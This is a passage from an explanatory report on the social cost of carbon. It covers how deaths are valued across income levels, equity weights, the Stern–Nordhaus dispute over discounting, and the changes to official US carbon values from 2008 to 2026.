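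Small changes in the elasticity can change the VSL greatly. When Pega and colleagues raised the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 for low-income countries, the average VSL there fell from $360,000 to about $60,000. They reasoned that very poor people can spare a smaller share of their income for safety. *Air quality co-benefits for human health and agriculture counterbalance costs*, a study of the Paris Agreement, used 0.8. In the example above, the poorer country's VSL today would be $1.6 million at an elasticity of 0.8 and about $320,000 at 1.5. A higher elasticity also makes the VSL grow faster as the country gets richer, so at 1.5 a death 80 years from now has a present value of about $700,000, more than twice that of a death today.

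### Do poor people's deaths count for less?

In the example, nine deaths in the poorer country count for less than one death in the United States. Many people find this repugnant. Climate change makes it worse, because hot, poor countries face some of the largest losses but have emitted little of the carbon dioxide.

Economists who defend the method say that a VSL measures what people would pay to reduce a risk, not what their lives are worth. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, which used the same method to value pandemic deaths, disclaims any attempt to measure the "intrinsic moral value" of lives. EPA adds that benefit-cost analysis has to value effects as the affected people would, or it can't show whether the winners could compensate the losers.

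EPA's Science Advisory Board has made a practical argument for using a lower VSL in poorer countries. Suppose a safety measure costs each resident of a poorer country $500 and lowers their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. If their VSL is $1 million, the measure is worth $100 to each of them, and they would rather spend the $500 on food or school fees. An analyst who used the US VSL of $10 million to treat people equally would put the benefit at $1,000 and recommend the measure, leaving the residents worse off by their own reckoning.

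This argument is good when the residents pay for their own safety. It is much weaker for carbon, because people elsewhere would pay much of the cost of cutting emissions and the residents never agreed to the risk. In that case, a low VSL reduces what emitters need to spend to protect the residents.

EPA does not apply the principle consistently either. Poor Americans would also pay less than rich ones to reduce a risk, but the agency uses one value for the whole country. Its advisers called this a "short-cut" and said that individual values would be correct in theory. According to Bressler, no national government gives richer citizens a higher VSL in its benefit-cost analyses, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers equal values closer to the truth. The decisions to value citizens equally and foreigners unequally are both political.

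An analyst could instead apply the global average VSL to everyone. If the world had four people in the poorer country for every American, that average would be $2.8 million. A death in the poorer country would then count for almost three times as much as before, and an American death for less than a third as much. According to EPA, Carleton and colleagues estimated mortality damage of $15 to $65 a tonne, depending on the scenario, with values based on willingness to pay, and $46 to $144 with a global average VSL. An analyst could also give everyone the US value, which would raise the worldwide cost of COVID-19 deaths from $29.4 trillion to $75.8 trillion, according to *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*.

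A uniform VSL changes only the value of deaths. If a drought costs a poor farmer $500 and a rich one $500, the two losses still count the same, although the poor farmer may go hungry. Equity weights deal with both problems. An equity weight is a multiplier that counts a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. It usually takes this form:

weight = (reference income ÷ the person's income)^η

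The exponent η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which also appears in the discount rate. If η is 1 and the reference is the world's average income, the weight in the example is 2.8 for people in the poorer country and 0.28 for Americans. Multiplying these weights by the VSLs of $1 million and $10 million gives $2.8 million for both, the same as the uniform VSL. *Air quality co-benefits for human health and agriculture counterbalance costs* tests a constant VSL for a similar reason, arguing that a global policymaker's distributional weights would counteract the differences between countries.

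With EPA's central value for η, 1.24, the weights more than reverse the difference.

| Method | One US death | One death in the poorer country | One US death and nine in the poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | $10 million | $1 million | $19 million |
| Uniform global VSL | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $28 million |
| Equity weights, η = 1 | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $28 million |
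| Equity weights, η = 1.24 | $2.1 million | $3.6 million | $34 million |

The table also gives present values for deaths 80 years from now if incomes in both countries grow at 2 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent, and the weights compare people alive in the same year.

The choice of reference income also changes the total. With US income as the reference and η at 1, each death counts for $10 million, and the ten together count for $100 million instead of $28 million. The deaths and the concern for equality are the same, but the analyst now measures harm in dollars taken from an American rather than from someone with an average income. The US reference is right if Americans are paying to cut the emissions, because it puts costs and benefits in the same unit. Quoting an equity-weighted SCC without its reference income leaves out a factor that can more than triple it.

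EPA used neither a uniform VSL nor equity weights, so that its figure would match the rest of its benefit-cost analysis. EPA examines who gains and who loses in separate studies. Pega and colleagues also keep values based on willingness to pay, but say that analysts must supplement them with a study of how costs and benefits fall on people with different incomes. Equity weights are more consistent than a uniform VSL because they apply to every kind of loss, but a uniform VSL is easier to explain and doesn't require a government to choose η.

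### What the method assumes about future people

All of these methods value the death of a person the analyst expects to exist, using that person's projected income and a willingness to trade money for safety inferred from studies of people alive today. They also assume that the added risk to that person is small. In Bressler's baseline, a million extra tonnes adds 226 deaths over 80 years, a risk of about 1 in 40 million for each person in a world of nine billion. Even all the warming in that scenario, which causes 4.6 million excess deaths a year at the end of the century, adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,200 for each person in a world of ten billion. People accept risks of this size for higher pay, so the VSL is a reasonable tool here, although it doesn't apply to certain death.

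Damages in EPA's calculation also have no effect on its population projections, however many people die. If heat kills a young woman in 2060, the model counts the loss but still includes the children she would have had. Bressler's model reduces the population when people die, and it counts the lost well-being of people who are never born because an ancestor died early. The philosopher John Broome calls these missing people "absences". Over the next few centuries, which discounting gives the most weight, absences add little to the loss from the deaths themselves. Including them therefore hardly affects the price of carbon, but it would matter a great deal for an event that prevented most future births.

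## What did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about?

Economists have argued about the discount rate most fiercely over the Stern Review (2006), a report on the economics of climate change. The British government commissioned it in 2005 from Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. It concluded that unchecked warming would be as bad as losing at least 5 percent of world output every year, and perhaps 20 percent, while preventing most of the damage would cost about 1 percent. Most economists had recommended small cuts in emissions at first and deeper ones later, an approach that Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, called the "climate-policy ramp". He used much of the same science as Stern and attributed their different conclusions to discounting.

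### The Ramsey formula

Both men worked with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

EPA also bases its discounting on this rule, in which r is the discount rate, ρ is the pure rate of time preference, η is the elasticity of marginal utility and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Raising η from 1 to 2 means that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, instead of half as much.

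To see where the formula comes from, suppose a society gives up one dollar today and invests it at a return of r. After t years it has e^(rt) dollars. Each of those dollars adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as a dollar today because people are richer, and time preference multiplies the weight of that welfare by e^(−ρt). The gain equals the sacrifice when these three factors multiply to 1, which happens when r = ρ + ηg. The philosopher Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calls this the "welfare-preserving rate of return on savings". An investment that earns more than this rate increases total welfare, and one that earns less reduces it.

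Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. In the 2007 *Journal of Economic Literature* version of his critique, Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, which gives about 5.5 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows the steps from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's.

| Values | ρ | η | g | r | $1,000 of harm in 100 years is worth today |
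|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's ρ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70 |
| Stern, with both | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.73 |

Stern's price for the same harm is 53 times Nordhaus's. The elasticity accounts for about as much of that gap as time preference does, though people usually remember the argument as one about time preference. Even changing the growth forecast, which is not an ethical choice, cuts the value by almost three-quarters in the last step, because an elasticity of 2 doubles the effect of every extra point of growth on the discount rate.

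### Why Stern set time preference near zero

Stern argued that people should not count for less because they are born later. He accepted discounting future welfare only because future people might not exist, and he put the chance of humanity's destruction at 0.1 percent a year. *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman, 2007), a report for Friends of the Earth that mostly sides with Stern, gives Stern's reply to critics who preferred a discount rate of 1.5 percent. He said that using that rate means telling your grandchildren that their lives matter half as much as yours because they live 50 years later.

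Stern still discounts money. At 1.3 percent growth, people a century from now are 3.6 times as rich, so with an elasticity of 1, an extra dollar for them counts as much as about 27 cents for someone today. He discounts the dollar because the recipient is richer, and the same reasoning would apply to a rich person alive today.

Greaves sets out two further arguments for a zero rate. First, suppose a woman could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life is surely the better outcome, since she gains and nobody loses. Yet a planner with a positive ρ may have to rank it as worse. The second argument applies discounting to the past. If welfare loses 1.5 percent of its value every year, a death in 1900 was more than six times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. A planner could avoid this by discounting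 only the future, but would then change their mind about the same trade-off as the years passed, without having learned anything.

The main philosophical objection is that people are entitled to care more about those close to them. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complained that Stern had ignored this "agent-relative" tradition, which goes back to David Hume and probably matches public attitudes. A parent who favours her own children over strangers does nothing wrong, and perhaps a generation may likewise favour its own children over its distant descendants. Stern's defenders answer that the parent's freedom to favour her children limits what morality can demand of her but doesn't make the strangers' welfare less valuable. This answer seems right for the SCC, because the SCC measures how much harm a tonne of emissions does, which is a separate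 matter from how much people owe to prevent it.

### Why Nordhaus used market returns

Nordhaus thought it was a mistake to choose ρ and η by moral reasoning and then use them in a model of the real economy. Economists can observe the return on capital and the growth of consumption, and for the formula to fit both, a modeller who raises η has to lower ρ. Nordhaus's earlier models started with a ρ of 3 percent and an η of 1, which gives a discount rate of 5 percent when consumption grows at 2 percent. By 2007 he had changed ρ to 1.5 percent and η to 2, which gives 5.5 percent at the same growth rate.

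He cared about the fit because money spent on cutting emissions has other uses. At Stern's rate, a government would spend up to $249 today to prevent $1,000 of harm in a century. Invested at 5.5 percent instead, the $249 would grow to about $52,700, enough to compensate the victims 50 times over. On this view, a government that puts too much into abatement and too little into factories, schools and research leaves future people poorer than they could have been. It should start with modest cuts and tighten them as the world gets richer.

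The argument holds only if somebody invests the $249 and keeps the proceeds for the people whom warming harms. If the government would otherwise give the money to today's consumers, those future people would never receive the $52,700. Greaves resolves much of the conflict by separating two choices. The Ramsey formula gives the right test when the alternative to a climate project is consumption now, but when the alternative is another investment for the same future people, the project must also beat that investment's return. A project that returns 3 percent could pass Stern's test and still benefit future people less than one that returns 5.5 percent.

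Money also cannot replace some losses. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that air conditioners and sea walls can make up for mild warming, but that it is hard to imagine what investment would make up for mass extinctions of species. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) also noted that markets do not offer a single return. Safe US Treasury bills had historically earned about 1 percent a year after inflation, and company shares about 7 percent. At 1 percent, $1,000 of harm a century from now is worth $370 today, and at 7 percent it is worth $1.15. Market rates therefore span a wider range than the rates Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about.

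The high rate is right if climate damage rises and falls with the economy, because preventing the damage is then a risky investment, like a share. Otherwise, the low rate is right. Weitzman thought damage to farming, coasts and nature might follow the economy only loosely. For a case halfway between the two, his method gives a rate of 1.7 percent for harm a century away, which is close to Stern's.

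The economists also argued about who was imposing values on whom. Nordhaus accused the Review of taking the viewpoint of a world planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire", and Weitzman complained of "philosopher-king" judgements. John Broome thinks both economists failed to notice their own ethics. He argues in *Philosophy protects the climate* that taking values from people's market preferences is itself an ethical theory, and a poor one in this case, because future generations do not trade in today's markets and so their preferences are ignored.

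This is a strong reply to the claim that market rates are democratic or neutral, but it doesn't answer the argument about investment. If capital returns 5.5 percent and somebody will actually invest it for future people, those people gain more from the investment than from a climate project returning 3 percent, whatever theory of value one holds.

### The wrinkle experiment

To show what near-zero time preference implies, Nordhaus imagined that scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that has no effect until 2200, then reduces each year's consumption by 0.1 percent forever. Using Stern's parameter values, he calculated that people today should make a one-time payment of 56 percent of one year's world consumption to remove it.

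When η is 1, losing 0.1 percent of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount however rich people are, so the discounting depends only on ρ and not on growth. Discounted at 0.1 percent a year, an annual loss of 0.1 percent adds up to 100 percent of one year's consumption, as seen from 2200. Discounting that total over the two centuries before 2200 leaves 82 percent. Because giving up most of a single year's consumption reduces welfare more than proportionately, a one-year loss of 1 − e^(−0.82), or 56 percent, reduces welfare as much as the wrinkle does. Half of the wrinkle's weight comes from losses after about 2890.

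With Nordhaus's own values, the same calculation gives a payment of about 0.003 percent of a year's consumption. He thought Stern's answer absurd and saw the same problem in the Review's damage estimates. In one of its scenarios, warming costs less than 1 percent of output in 2050, 2.9 percent in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200. The Review reported this as equivalent to losing 14.4 percent every year starting now, because the centuries after 2200 dominate the average.

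The experiment is a good reason to distrust any figure that depends on the year 2890, but it is a weaker argument against treating generations equally than it looks. If ρ stays at 0.1 percent and only η rises to 2, the payment falls from 56 percent to about half a percent, because the people who suffer the wrinkle are so much richer than the people who would pay to remove it. Someone who finds 56 percent absurd can therefore reject Stern's elasticity and still treat generations equally.

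### Dasgupta's complaint about the elasticity

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta took this position in *Accounting for well-being*. He had "little problem" with 0.1 percent for time preference but found an elasticity of 1 "deeply unsatisfactory" because it gives so little weight to the difference between rich and poor. He also compared the carbon prices from the rival models. Ackerman gives nearly the same prices and confirms that they are per ton of carbon. A ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so the last column converts the prices to the unit used for the SCC today, without adjusting for inflation.

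| Model and values | Per ton of carbon | Per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's DICE, with his own values | $13 | $4 |
| DICE, with Stern's time preference | about $150 | $41 |
| Stern Review | $310 | $85 |

Changing the time preference alone makes the DICE price more than 11 times as high. The remaining factor of two comes from other differences between the models.

Dasgupta thought the clearest problem with Stern's values was the saving rate they imply. In a simple economy where investments return 4 percent, the best share of income to save is (r − ρ) ÷ (ηr), which is 3.9 ÷ 4, or 97.5 percent. Britain was saving about 15 percent. The economist Brad DeLong replied that this result depends on leaving out technological progress, and that Stern's values imply believable saving rates once it is included. The formula does seem to overstate saving under both sets of values, since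 Nordhaus's give 36 percent.

Ackerman reports that Dasgupta suggested an elasticity between 2 and 4. With Stern's other values, an elasticity of 4 gives a discount rate of 5.3 percent, almost the same as Nordhaus's, without giving anyone less weight because of when they were born. More concern for equality means doing less for future generations here because all these economists expect future people to be richer, so spending on them takes from the poor to give to the rich. Stern answered that anyone who believed in such a high elasticity should be demanding radical redistribution among people alive today.

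His team also tested how much the Review's conclusion depended on these choices. In its main case, climate change reduced consumption by the equivalent of 10.9 percent. Raising ρ to 1.5 percent lowered this loss to 3.3 percent, and raising η to 2 lowered it to 3.4 percent. Both losses still exceed the 1 percent cost of cutting emissions, but the team changed only one value at a time, while Nordhaus's calibration changes both. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who favoured a positive ρ, ran a stronger test. He took the Review's costs and its damages under high climate sensitivity, set η at 2, and found that cutting emissions was worthwhile for any ρ below 8.5 percent. So cutting emissions is still worthwhile under more conventional discounting if one accepts Stern's damage estimates, which were higher than most.

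### Uncertainty and the worst cases

Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus that the Review's results depended on its low discount rate. He guessed that most economists would choose 2 percent for ρ, 2 for η and 2 percent for growth, a "trio of twos" that gives a discount rate of 6 percent. He considered spending 1 percent of output now to prevent a loss of 5 percent of output a century from now. At Stern's rate the benefit is 4.5 times the cost, and at 6 percent it is about a tenth of the cost.

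But he did not conclude that 6 percent was correct. If an analyst thinks the two rates are equally likely to be right, $1,000 of harm in a century is worth either $249 or about $3 today, for an average of $126. A single rate of about 2 percent gives the same value. Averaging the rates instead would give 3.7 percent and a value of only $26, which is wrong because the low-rate case accounts for nearly all of the expected value. The longer the horizon, the closer the effective rate moves to the lowest rate that might be right.

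Weitzman's larger point was that the best reason to cut emissions was to insure against a small chance of catastrophe, and that both sides were arguing about the wrong part of the problem. Their models compared slightly less consumption now with slightly more later, in a world that keeps getting richer. He put the chance of more than 6 °C of further warming within a century at very roughly 3 percent, based on figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and nobody knew what that much warming would do. He later developed this argument into a formal theorem. He thought the Review might turn out to be right for the wrong reasons, but he did not endorse Stern's programme. He preferred to raise carbon prices steadily while governments spent money on detecting disasters early.

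The Ramsey formula shows why bad outcomes matter so much. If consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year, g is negative, and even Nordhaus's values give a discount rate of −0.5 percent. Harm of $1,000 in a century then counts as $1,650 today. Suppose, for illustration, that such a century has a 3 percent chance and that otherwise the world grows as each man expected. The present value of the harm rises from $4.73 to $54 for Nordhaus and from $249 to $316 for Stern. The ratio between their values falls from 53 to 6, although neither man has changed his view of time preference or equality. Stern (2014) argued in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* that many of his critics had misapplied discounting, partly because they paid too little attention to how large the damage could be.

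### How far opinion has converged

Experts have since moved towards a discount rate much nearer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on long-term discounting, mostly economists. The rates these experts recommended ranged from 0 to 10 percent and averaged 2.27 percent, but more than three-quarters of the experts found 2 percent acceptable. At 2 percent, $1,000 of harm a century from now is worth $138 today, which is more than half the value at Stern's rate and 29 times the value at Nordhaus's.

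Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, also found strong support for a 2 percent discount rate among philosophers who specialise in discounting, although only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. When the researchers put the philosophers' values into a recent update of DICE, the recommended climate policy was in line with the United Nations targets. Nordhaus's own 2016 version of DICE, however, kept ρ at 1.5 percent and lowered η to 1.45, which still gives a discount rate of 4.4 percent at 2 percent growth.

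The economists and philosophers agree on the discount rate but not on the reasons for it. Most of the economists in the survey by Drupp and colleagues did not follow the simple Ramsey formula when they chose a rate. One of the philosophers thought it acceptable, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people we are close to, which Stern would reject.

EPA's central rate of 2 percent also combines the two traditions. It is based on market interest rates, as Nordhaus wanted, but on those for safe government debt rather than returns on capital in general. The resulting time preference, 0.2 percent, is close to the one Stern had defended on moral grounds. Because both market and moral arguments can lead to 2 percent, it is a reasonable default for a public agency. It would be harder to defend if real interest rates rose permanently, because the market argument would again support a higher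 rate than the moral one.

### Harm that starts soon and lasts

The wrinkle and the $1,000 of harm both lie far in the future, where small differences in the discount rate have the largest effect. Other harms could begin within a few years and reduce consumption every year afterwards. The present value of a permanent 1 percent loss of consumption that starts now is 1 percent of a year's consumption divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate.

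| Values | Discount rate minus growth | Present value, in years of today's consumption | Share from the first 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 10 | 5% |
| EPA, at 2% growth | 0.68% | 1.5 | 29% |
| Nordhaus | 3.5% | 0.3 | 83% |

Stern's value is still 35 times Nordhaus's, compared with more than 17,000 times for the wrinkle. Even on Nordhaus's assumptions, people should give up more than a quarter of a year's consumption to prevent this loss, mostly for the sake of people who are alive now or soon will be. A high discount rate therefore doesn't justify ignoring a harm that is likely to start soon. The rate does determine whether the centuries after the first 50 years add modestly to the loss or make up nearly all of it, and the experts' 2 percent is a compromise that doesn't prove which is right.

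Both calibrations also assume that future people will exist. Greaves notes that the standard framework treats population as given, and Broome complains that climate economists have overlooked how their policies change who is born. If a harm eliminated those future people, there would be no consumption growth for g to measure and nobody to receive Nordhaus's $52,700.

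## Why has the official US figure changed so much?

In 2008, US agencies had no common price for a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 EPA valued a tonne at $190, and by 2026 the federal government again had no price for it. Between 2008 and 2026, the figure fell as low as $1. Some of these changes came from new evidence, and others from decisions about whose losses to count and how heavily to discount them.

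The table gives the main official values. They are for a tonne emitted in 2020, except the two from 2019, which are for emissions around 2030. The last column adjusts for inflation.

| Year | Value per tonne | Dollar year | Discount rate | Scope | In 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Court rejects a value of zero | – | – | – | – |
| 2010 | $26 | 2007 | 3% | Global | $32 |
| 2013 | $43 | 2007 | 3% | Global | $53 |
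| 2016 | $42 | 2007 | 3% | Global | $51 |
| 2019 | $8 | 2016 | 3% | US only | $9 |
| 2019 | $1 | 2016 | 7% | US only | $1 |
| 2021 | $51 | 2020 | 3% | Global | $51 |
| 2023 | $190 | 2020 | 2% | Global | $190 |
| 2025 | Withdrawn | – | – | – | – |

The 2010 and 2013 values are better known as $21 and $33, the figures for a tonne emitted in 2010. The value rises with the year of emission because a later tonne adds to the warming of an already warmer world with a larger economy to damage.

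### From zero to $42

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel-economy standards for light trucks. It put dollar values on several benefits of burning less fuel but none on the avoided carbon dioxide, because published estimates varied so widely. States and environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against the agency in 2007 and issued an amended opinion in 2008. The judges accepted that the estimates varied, but held that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero".

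Agencies now needed a number, and at first they improvised one. A 2009 fuel-economy rule used $2 a tonne for damage inside the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. That year the Obama administration convened the Interagency Working Group (IWG) to agree on common values, which it published in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The IWG used DICE, PAGE and FUND with discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent and treated 3 percent as the central case. It counted damage worldwide, and its central value was $21 a tonne. It also estimated, very roughly, that 7 to 23 percent of the damage would fall on the United States. Counting only that share would have reduced the central value to between $1.50 and $5.

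The 2013 update raised the value by almost two-thirds, entirely because of changes to the models. The IWG kept its discount rates, economic scenarios and assumptions about climate sensitivity (the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air), but switched to newer versions of the three models. DICE and PAGE, for example, now included explicit damage from rising seas. Pindyck complained that same year that the damage functions in these models were made up, so it is doubtful how much real evidence the new versions contained. The 2016 update hardly changed the carbon figure but added values for methane and nitrous oxide.

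### Counting only damage inside the United States

In 2017 President Trump disbanded the IWG, withdrew its values and ordered agencies to follow Circular A-4. The circular is guidance on regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major rules. Under the 2003 version then in force, agencies were expected to use default discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and to focus on effects inside the United States. The IWG had departed from this guidance on both points.

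EPA kept similar models and assumptions but counted only domestic damage and used the circular's two discount rates. In a 2019 rule on power plants, this gave $8 a tonne at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent. The IWG's 2016 value for a tonne emitted in 2030, at 3 percent, is about $57 in the same dollars, so leaving out foreign damage cut the figure to about a seventh. The higher discount rate cut it further, to about an eighth of the $8, though rounding makes that ratio imprecise.

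The 7 percent rate also gives harm a century from now about one forty-fifth of the weight it has at 3 percent. Combined with a domestic scope, which excludes people in other countries, this rate produces a figure that counts almost only harm to Americans living before 2100.

A US-only figure doesn't have to be as small as $8. Kopits and colleagues found damage to the United States of $46 to $99 a tonne, which is 20 to 43 percent of EPA's global value for the same year of emission and discount rate. The older models had little country-level evidence, so the $8 reflects their weaknesses as well as the decision to count only damage to the United States.

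### Should the figure stop at the border?

Most published estimates count damage worldwide. Supporters of a global value argue that US damage can't be cleanly separated from damage elsewhere, because losses abroad also affect Americans. A drought in another country can raise US food prices, interrupt supplies to US factories or push people to migrate. The models used in 2019 left out most of these effects.

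Their other main argument is reciprocity. Imagine seven identical countries, where each tonne of emissions does $10 of damage to every country, or $70 in all. Cutting a tonne costs $40. A country that counts only its own damage will refuse, since it would pay $40 to save itself $10. If all seven reason this way, none of them will cut emissions. But if all seven use the global figure and cut one tonne each, every country pays $40 and avoids $70 of damage.

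A country that cuts alone still loses $30, and it comes out ahead only if its example persuades at least four others to follow. The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters of a domestic value doubt that other countries will reciprocate fully. These supporters also think federal agencies should judge rules by their effects on the people who live under them and pay for them. On this view, an agency that spends American money to protect foreigners is giving foreign aid, and Congress should decide how much to give.

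The dispute is partly about what the figure is for. A domestic value reasonably measures how much Americans gain from a cut in emissions, although it should include their gains from other countries' responses. It is wrong as a measure of the harm done by a tonne, because most of that harm falls outside the US. A corrective charge based on the $8 figure would have left about six-sevenths of the estimated damage unpriced.

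### What raised $51 to $190

The Biden administration re-established the IWG in 2021, and the group restored its 2016 values, adjusted for inflation. The $51 figure is the old $42 in newer dollars. It was more than six times the $8 it replaced, but the increase was not based on new evidence about the climate.

EPA based its 2023 figure on new evidence and a lower discount rate. In their paper on GIVE, Rennert and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by starting with the 2016 version of DICE and replacing its parts one group at a time.

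| Step | SCC | Added by this step | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | – | – |
| New climate model and projections, with discounting at 3% | $59 | $15 | 11% |
| New damage functions | $80 | $21 | 15% |
| Discount rate cut from 3% to 2% | $185 | $105 | 74% |

The cut in the discount rate accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in this table, but that share depends on the order of the steps. The changes multiply each other, so each one adds more dollars the later it comes. If the cut had come first and raised DICE's $44 by the same proportion, it would have added about $58, or 41 percent of the total rise. The first step also includes some of the effect of discounting, because it replaces DICE's own higher rate with 3 percent.

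Comparing estimates at the same discount rate avoids most of this problem. At 3 percent, GIVE's estimate is $80, which is 57 percent higher than the official $51. At 2.5 percent, the official estimate for a tonne emitted in 2030 rose from the IWG's $89 to EPA's $140, also an increase of 57 percent. So new research on the climate, the economy and damages multiplied the official figure by about 1.6, and the lower discount rate by about 2.4.

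The lower rate partly reflected newer data on interest rates. In the 2003 circular, OMB based its 3 percent rate on what long-term government debt had earned after inflation over the previous 30 years. By the time OMB revised the circular in 2023, interest rates had been falling for decades, and a similar calculation gave 2 percent.

But OMB also made choices in 2023 that no data could settle. The 7 percent rate in the old circular represented the return on private capital, and by dropping it as a default, OMB sided against Nordhaus on which market return matters. The revised circular also recommended global values for greenhouse gases. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, later objected that EPA's 2024 rule for power plants relied on a global value of about $220 a tonne, discounted at 2 percent. It argued that regulators should normally show results at a range of rates.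 This is a fair criticism of relying on one number, and the usual remedy is to publish several values.

### How the price went back to zero

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the IWG again and ordered agencies to return to the 2003 circular as far as the law allowed. He also told EPA to consider eliminating the calculation. Nine days later, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*, the Department of Transportation barred its staff from using SCC estimates, which it said had "a poor basis in empirical science". In May, OMB told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a law plainly required it.

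The first large test was the endangerment finding, EPA's 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. It required the agency to limit vehicle emissions. In February 2026, EPA repealed the finding and all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks.

In 2024 EPA estimated that its latest vehicle standards would produce net benefits of about $2.3 trillion by 2055. In 2026 it estimated that repealing them would produce between a net loss of $180 billion and a net gain of $920 billion, depending on oil prices and on how many years of drivers' fuel costs it counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) shows that the emissions estimates hardly changed, with 8,225 million tonnes prevented by the standards in the first analysis and 8,300 million tonnes added by the repeal in the second. In the 2026 analysis, EPA put no dollar value on the climate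 damage from those tonnes or on the health effects of other pollutants.

Multiplying the 8,300 million tonnes by each official value gives a rough idea of what the omission is worth. This ignores differences in dollar years and how the value changes over time.

| Official value | Cost of the extra emissions |
|---|---|
| $1 (2019, US only, 7%) | $8 billion |
| $8 (2019, US only, 3%) | $66 billion |
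| $51 (2021, global, 3%) | $423 billion |
| $190 (2023, global, 2%) | $1,577 billion |

Any SCC above about $111 a tonne turns even EPA's most favourable scenario into a net loss. Chemnick (2025), in *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding*, reported that EPA had asserted in a draft of the analysis that any reliable estimate of climate harm would be "orders of magnitude" smaller than the benefits of the repeal. Compared with the $920 billion, this is roughly true of the two values from 2019 but false of the other two. Chemnick also pointed out that the first Trump administration had used a small SCC, while the draft effectively set the harm at zero.

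The dollar estimates had no formal role in the decision. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states in a footnote that the agency does not rely on the impact analysis for any of its reasons. Its main reason was that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. Because EPA did not rely on the analysis, the missing climate value may be harder to challenge in court than the one in the 2006 fuel-economy rule, where the issuing agency had relied on its calculations.

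EPA also argued that the standards were futile, because even eliminating all emissions from US vehicles would change the world's temperature by less than the margin of error in measuring it. EPA is right that the effect is small. By the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's rule of thumb, 8,300 million tonnes warms the planet by about 0.004 °C. But a change too small to measure can still do great damage when it affects billions of people for centuries, and economists developed the SCC to add up this kind of harm. At $190 a tonne, the damage from those emissions comes to more than $1.5 trillion.

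In September 2026, EPA repealed most of its 2024 standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. EPA estimated that the repeal would save $160 billion, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review by Congress's audit office. A fact sheet from EPA (2026) puts the savings at up to $310 billion and lists no cost for the additional emissions. It calls any harm to health from power plants' greenhouse gases "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" to regulate. Two years earlier, EPA had estimated that the same standards would bring net climate and health benefits of $370 billion by 2047, according to *Coming soon*, a briefing by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which opposes the repeal.

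Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that the climate and health benefits lost by repealing the vehicle and power plant standards are worth over five times the savings. Health benefits account for about $780 billion of a total in the trillions, so most of the loss is climate damage. Researchers at the institute built GIVE and, as expected, use a high SCC. But for the power plants, they find that the health damage from soot and smog alone is more than double EPA's estimated savings. If they are right, that repeal fails a benefit-cost test even with carbon priced at zero.

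### States that still use a value

Some states' SCC rules do not depend on current federal policy. Washington's 2019 clean electricity law refers to the IWG's 2016 table at a discount rate of 2.5 percent. A 2023 Minnesota law requires the state's utility regulator to use EPA's newer estimates, with global damages and a central rate of 2 percent. New York's environment department chose 2 percent as its central rate in 2020, three years before EPA did. Colorado requires its utility regulator to consider a carbon value when it reviews plans for new power plants.

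In 2020 dollars, Washington State's value for a tonne emitted in 2020 is about $76 and Minnesota's is $190, although both count damage to the whole world. Most of the gap comes from the discount rate and newer research.

### Evidence and choice

The increase in 2013 and the 57 percent rise at constant discount rates in 2023 came from new research, or at least from new models. The sevenfold cut after 2017 came from a decision to ignore damage abroad, which the Biden administration reversed in 2021 by counting that damage again. The fall in the discount rate to 2 percent was partly a response to data and partly a decision, because interest rates had fallen but the government still had to choose which interest rate to use.

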